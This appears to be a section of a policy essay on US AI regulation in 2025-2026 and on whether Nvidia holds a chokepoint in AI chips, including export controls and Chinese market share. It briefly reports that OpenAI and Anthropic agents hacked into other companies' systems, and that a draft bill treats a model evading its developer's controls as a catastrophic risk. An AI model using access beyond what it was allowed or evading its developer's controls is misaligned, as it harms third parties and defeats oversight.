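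Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and would bar developers from deploying one without taking part in the testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill moved closer to Dally's position because the penalty applies at deployment, but whether a developer must take part still depends on the model and not on its application. The bill also defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover models like DeepSeek-V3 unless Congress changed the definition.

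In June 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, less than two weeks after he postponed signing a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Early access is much weaker than a license, but it still lets officials examine a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen an application for it.

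The main AI bill before Congress in late 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the draft's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies and their frontier models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours to report it.

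Anthropic's draft AI bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A judge in Washington would decide whether to block the model.

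Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, which must show that a model is about to cause a catastrophe. Under a licensing regime, the company must show that its model is safe enough. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

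The draft does not require permission for release, which Dally could find somewhat reassuring. But its three sources of risk are unrelated to sectors such as medicine or banking, and one of them is loss of control, which he called science fiction.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Nvidia went further than Dally had in 2023 by signing a White House accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as designed, and to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

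The accord at first had no deadlines. On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

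The accord partly supports Dally, because the government chose cooperation over licenses, as it had with the voluntary commitments of 2023. It doesn't fit his view that oversight should follow the application, because the auditors will examine the companies' models regardless of how customers use them. Hartzog's criticism applies closely to the accord, which consists largely of audits and internal controls and leaves the companies' incentives unchanged. Those incentives could change if the government makes the promises binding, which the White House was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Nvidia would then have a legal duty to let outsiders check the models it builds, but still no duty to check what its customers train on its chips.

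## Does anyone control a chokepoint in AI?

Dally told the senators that a government that finds AI models hard to control would not succeed by trying to control the chips developers need to train them, because "no nation, and certainly no company," controls a chokepoint in AI development. Of his three main claims, this one mattered most to Nvidia's sales.

### Dally's reasons

In his written statement, Dally supported the claim by pointing out that researchers publish their algorithms, anyone can send AI software across the world "at the press of a button," and many tools and foundation models are open source. He added that thousands of startups were working on new models and that American computing platforms compete with others from around the world. He conceded that the American platforms may be the most efficient and the easiest to use, but wrote that they are "not the only viable alternatives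 for developers abroad."

Only the point about computing platforms is directly about chips. A single scarce input can create a chokepoint even if everything else is freely available, and a developer with a published algorithm still needs hardware to run it. Dally also wrote that the startups work on "GPU-powered systems," so the large number of startups means that many developers need chips like Nvidia's.

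In his written testimony, Dally concluded from the lack of a chokepoint that rules for safe AI need "the participation of every major power" and "will not be effective" without it. When he spoke, he asked only for "multilateral and multi-stakeholder" cooperation and did not mention the major powers. The written conclusion depends heavily on the claim that there is no chokepoint, because if a few countries controlled something that every developer needs, they could set conditions for other countries without their agreement.

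### The nuclear comparison

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal compared AI to nuclear technology. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that the United States cooperates with adversaries on nuclear safety but does everything it can to stop American companies from helping the Chinese and Russian nuclear programs. That effort includes limits on selling "chokepoint technologies" for enrichment. In October 2022, the Biden administration had taken a first step toward similar limits for AI by blocking sales to China of some high-performance chips and the equipment to make them. Blumenthal asked where the country should draw the line on hardware.

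Dally said the difference is that "there really isn't a chokepoint." Other companies in America, Asia and Europe make chips that can be used for AI, so customers who can't buy Nvidia's will buy theirs. He then argued that software makes a chip useful. If the standard AI chips came from another country, such as Singapore, he said, programmers would start writing software for them. That software would make the chips dominant, and leadership in the technology would move from the United States to that country.

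Dally did not object to every limit. He wanted the government to weigh national security and misuse against the American lead, and he had told Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that Nvidia must be "very careful about who we sell our technology to." But his argument holds only if other chips are good enough for buyers to use and enough buyers switch to them for programmers to follow.

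The nuclear comparison has another weakness, which Dally did not mention. Enrichment equipment has few lawful buyers, whereas more than 40,000 companies use Nvidia's platforms, according to Dally. Controls on AI chips therefore cost exporters much more than controls on enrichment equipment, and officials have many more customers to check.

### Smith's and Blumenthal's replies

Smith had just told Blumenthal that the United States led in three areas: GPUs, cloud services and foundation models. He suggested a system of export controls that would "weave" them together. The government might let Nvidia send chips to a country it was worried about if they went to a licensed data center run by a trusted company. The models would run securely there, some uses would be prohibited, and the operator would have to know its customers, as banks must.

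An exporter has little power over a chip after selling it, which is a basic problem with chip controls. This proposal deals with that problem because a cloud company keeps the chips it rents out and can cut off a customer. Like Smith's licensing plan, the proposal would also bring business to Microsoft.

After Dally's reply, Smith rejected the argument that refusing to sell is pointless because someone else will. He said he did not want to look back after retiring and find that Microsoft had done something bad for that reason. He said that refusing to let customers abuse people's rights was "the best reason in the world to lose some business." Hartzog agreed and added that the country should not want to win a "race to violate human rights."

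Smith's answer is about what a company should be willing to do. It doesn't rebut Dally's prediction, because a company can be right to refuse a sale even if the buyer still gets chips. Blumenthal said that most AI companies rent their computing power, so a country could get around export controls without importing any chips. He wanted anyone "leasing out a supercomputer" to make sure that the customer was not the Chinese army.

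### Other chips, and how good they are

Dally's claim does not separate whether substitutes exist from how good they are and how long switching takes. Substitutes do exist. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Two leading developers can therefore train frontier models without relying on Nvidia alone, which is good evidence for the "certainly no company" part of the claim.

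Nvidia's position is still very strong. In a March 2026 letter to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Blumenthal cited a Bloomberg figure that put the company's share of the market for high-end data center GPUs at roughly 90%. They also wrote that Nvidia "effectively controls which companies can compete in AI" (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). That goes too far, since the 90% covers only GPUs and leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, though most developers can't design their own.

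The senators also distinguished training a model from running it afterward, which is called inference. They found more competition in inference, where the startup Groq sold specialized chips. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's designs and hire many of its key staff. The senators feared the deal would remove a rival.

Chip quality matters for frontier training because developers need so many chips. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is a reasonable speed for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, and about 40% of its peak.

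10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

A developer that wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,000 such chips. If it used a rival's chip that ran half as fast, it would need about 64,000, along with the buildings, networking and electricity to run them. A developer can still use slower chips, but the extra cost may hardly matter for a small model and rises quickly as models get larger.

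### How long switching takes

The best evidence on how long switching would take comes from Dally's account of Nvidia's history. In 2006 the company released CUDA, software that lets programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. It then had to persuade people to write for the chips "one developer at a time," and AlexNet's success came six years after CUDA's release. By 2023 Nvidia offered more than 300 libraries of ready-made code, and more than 4 million developers worked with its products.

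Dally told the senators that software could shift leadership to another country. The same software now keeps customers with Nvidia. Warren and Blumenthal argued that CUDA makes it difficult to change suppliers, and they quoted Huang's 2024 boast that "even when the competitor's chips are free, it's not cheap enough." Huang was talking about the total cost of running a data center. His claim is hard to reconcile with Dally's picture of buyers who simply get their chips somewhere else.

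A large company can pay engineers to rewrite its software, as Google did for its own chips, but a university laboratory or a startup may not be able to. Nvidia therefore has a great deal of power over many developers for several years at a time, but much less over the richest ones.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies to manufacture them, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). After the hearing, Hawley asked in writing what would happen to Nvidia's supply if Taiwan "were invaded tomorrow." Dally replied that Nvidia would have to look elsewhere for many of its parts and services if its suppliers there stopped work. He did not say whether anyone else could provide them. Asked how the United States could ensure its access to semiconductors, he recommended secure access to manufacturing around the world, including in Taiwan, Korea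 and the United States.

The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make logic chips below 10 nanometers, the most advanced class at the time, and that South Korea had the other 8%. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably lower now, but a new plant takes years to build. TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's AI chips as well as Nvidia's, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to either of them still depends on Taiwan.

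The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on a chip. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

These stages are much closer to being a chokepoint than chip design is. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan together control most of the supply, though Dally's wording is accurate in the narrow sense that no single nation controls every stage. American rules also already apply to many chips that other countries make with American technology. This weakens Dally's conclusion that rules need every major power to take part. A few allied governments can restrict the supply of advanced chips without China's consent, although they can't control what China makes for itself.

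### China's own chips

China is the main test of Dally's prediction, because its companies have faced American chip controls since October 2022. Figures from the market researcher IDC, which TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarizes, cover data center AI chips sold in China in the first half of 2026:

| Supplier | Share of shipments | Chips shipped |
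|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| Alibaba's T-Head | 7% | not given |
| Cambricon | 5% | not given |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | not given |
| Hygon | 3% | not given |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, or by about 530,000 chips. Huawei had shipped more than 300,000 in the same months of 2025, so its growth offset at most about half of that loss. Most of the smaller Chinese suppliers also grew. Buyers bought other chips, as Dally had said they would.

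The later steps of Dally's argument have not happened so far. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese suppliers had passed half of their home market by July, while Nvidia kept its lead in the most demanding work. Shipment figures also count slow and fast chips equally. Warren and Blumenthal wrote that American export controls have so far kept China from making enough leading-edge AI chips to compete with Nvidia.

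China's best models are only months behind the American ones. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the American lead could grow to as much as nine months. Four years of controls should have left Chinese developers much further behind if chips were a perfect chokepoint. But the controls had large gaps during those years, and some Chinese developers trained on Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers, so their results don't show how well they would do with Chinese chips alone.

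### Closing the cloud route

On November 19, 2026, three years after Blumenthal asked for checks on who rents computing power, a Commerce Department rule requiring some of those checks took effect. The department's export control agency, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds license requirements for sending the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception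 for many American companies.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 rates about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. The rule could therefore keep frontier training out of rented data centers while allowing smaller and more efficient models.

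The rule puts much of Smith's proposal into effect for chips and cloud services. Overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But the November rule formally removed an export control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing.

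American AI companies are themselves restricting the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for rivals to use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese developers therefore face limits in all three areas Smith named, though not through a single system of export controls.

### Do the controls work?

People familiar with two Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.AI, gave Reuters the most direct evidence that controls slow Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and the new rule could delay the release until 2027.

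If Chinese chips were a close substitute, Moonshot would have little reason to expect such a delay. But Moonshot's forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause. Z.AI was already late before the rule took effect, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, so its delay is weak evidence about chips. Z.AI has since released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

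Huang has argued the opposite, that controls strengthened Nvidia's competitors. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that he told the Associated Press Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, and that its Chinese rivals had since become "giants." The controls initially stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. By the time Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips, so lifting the restriction did not bring the customers back.

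That episode supports Dally's warning that lost markets can be hard to recover, though some of Huawei's growth would probably have come without American controls. Beijing promotes Chinese chips, and Chinese companies need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow, as China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) noted.

Export controls can set back a country's AI developers now and strengthen its chip industry later. A developer that loses access to chips falls behind within months, while a chip industry takes years to build factories and attract programmers. Controls are therefore most useful to a government that expects the next few years of AI to matter most, and look worse to one that expects a long competition, especially if Chinese manufacturers learn to do without foreign machines.

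### Nvidia's interest

Nvidia sells the product that these controls restrict. If Congress decided that the company held a chokepoint, it would have reason to limit Nvidia's exports and to investigate it as a monopoly, so Dally's claim served Nvidia's interests. That is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't refute it, and Google and Huawei do make chips of their own.

Nvidia has been less willing to defend its position in public since then. Huang declined to testify at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI on June 11, 2026, and dined privately with Republican senators the following month. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Warren asked whether Huang had been lobbying against bills to keep advanced chips from China's military.

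Huang resigned in November 2026, Nvidia announced, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, although the Commerce and Justice departments say Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. If the investigators are right, some buyers in China wanted Nvidia's chips enough to break the law, even though they could have bought Huawei's legally.
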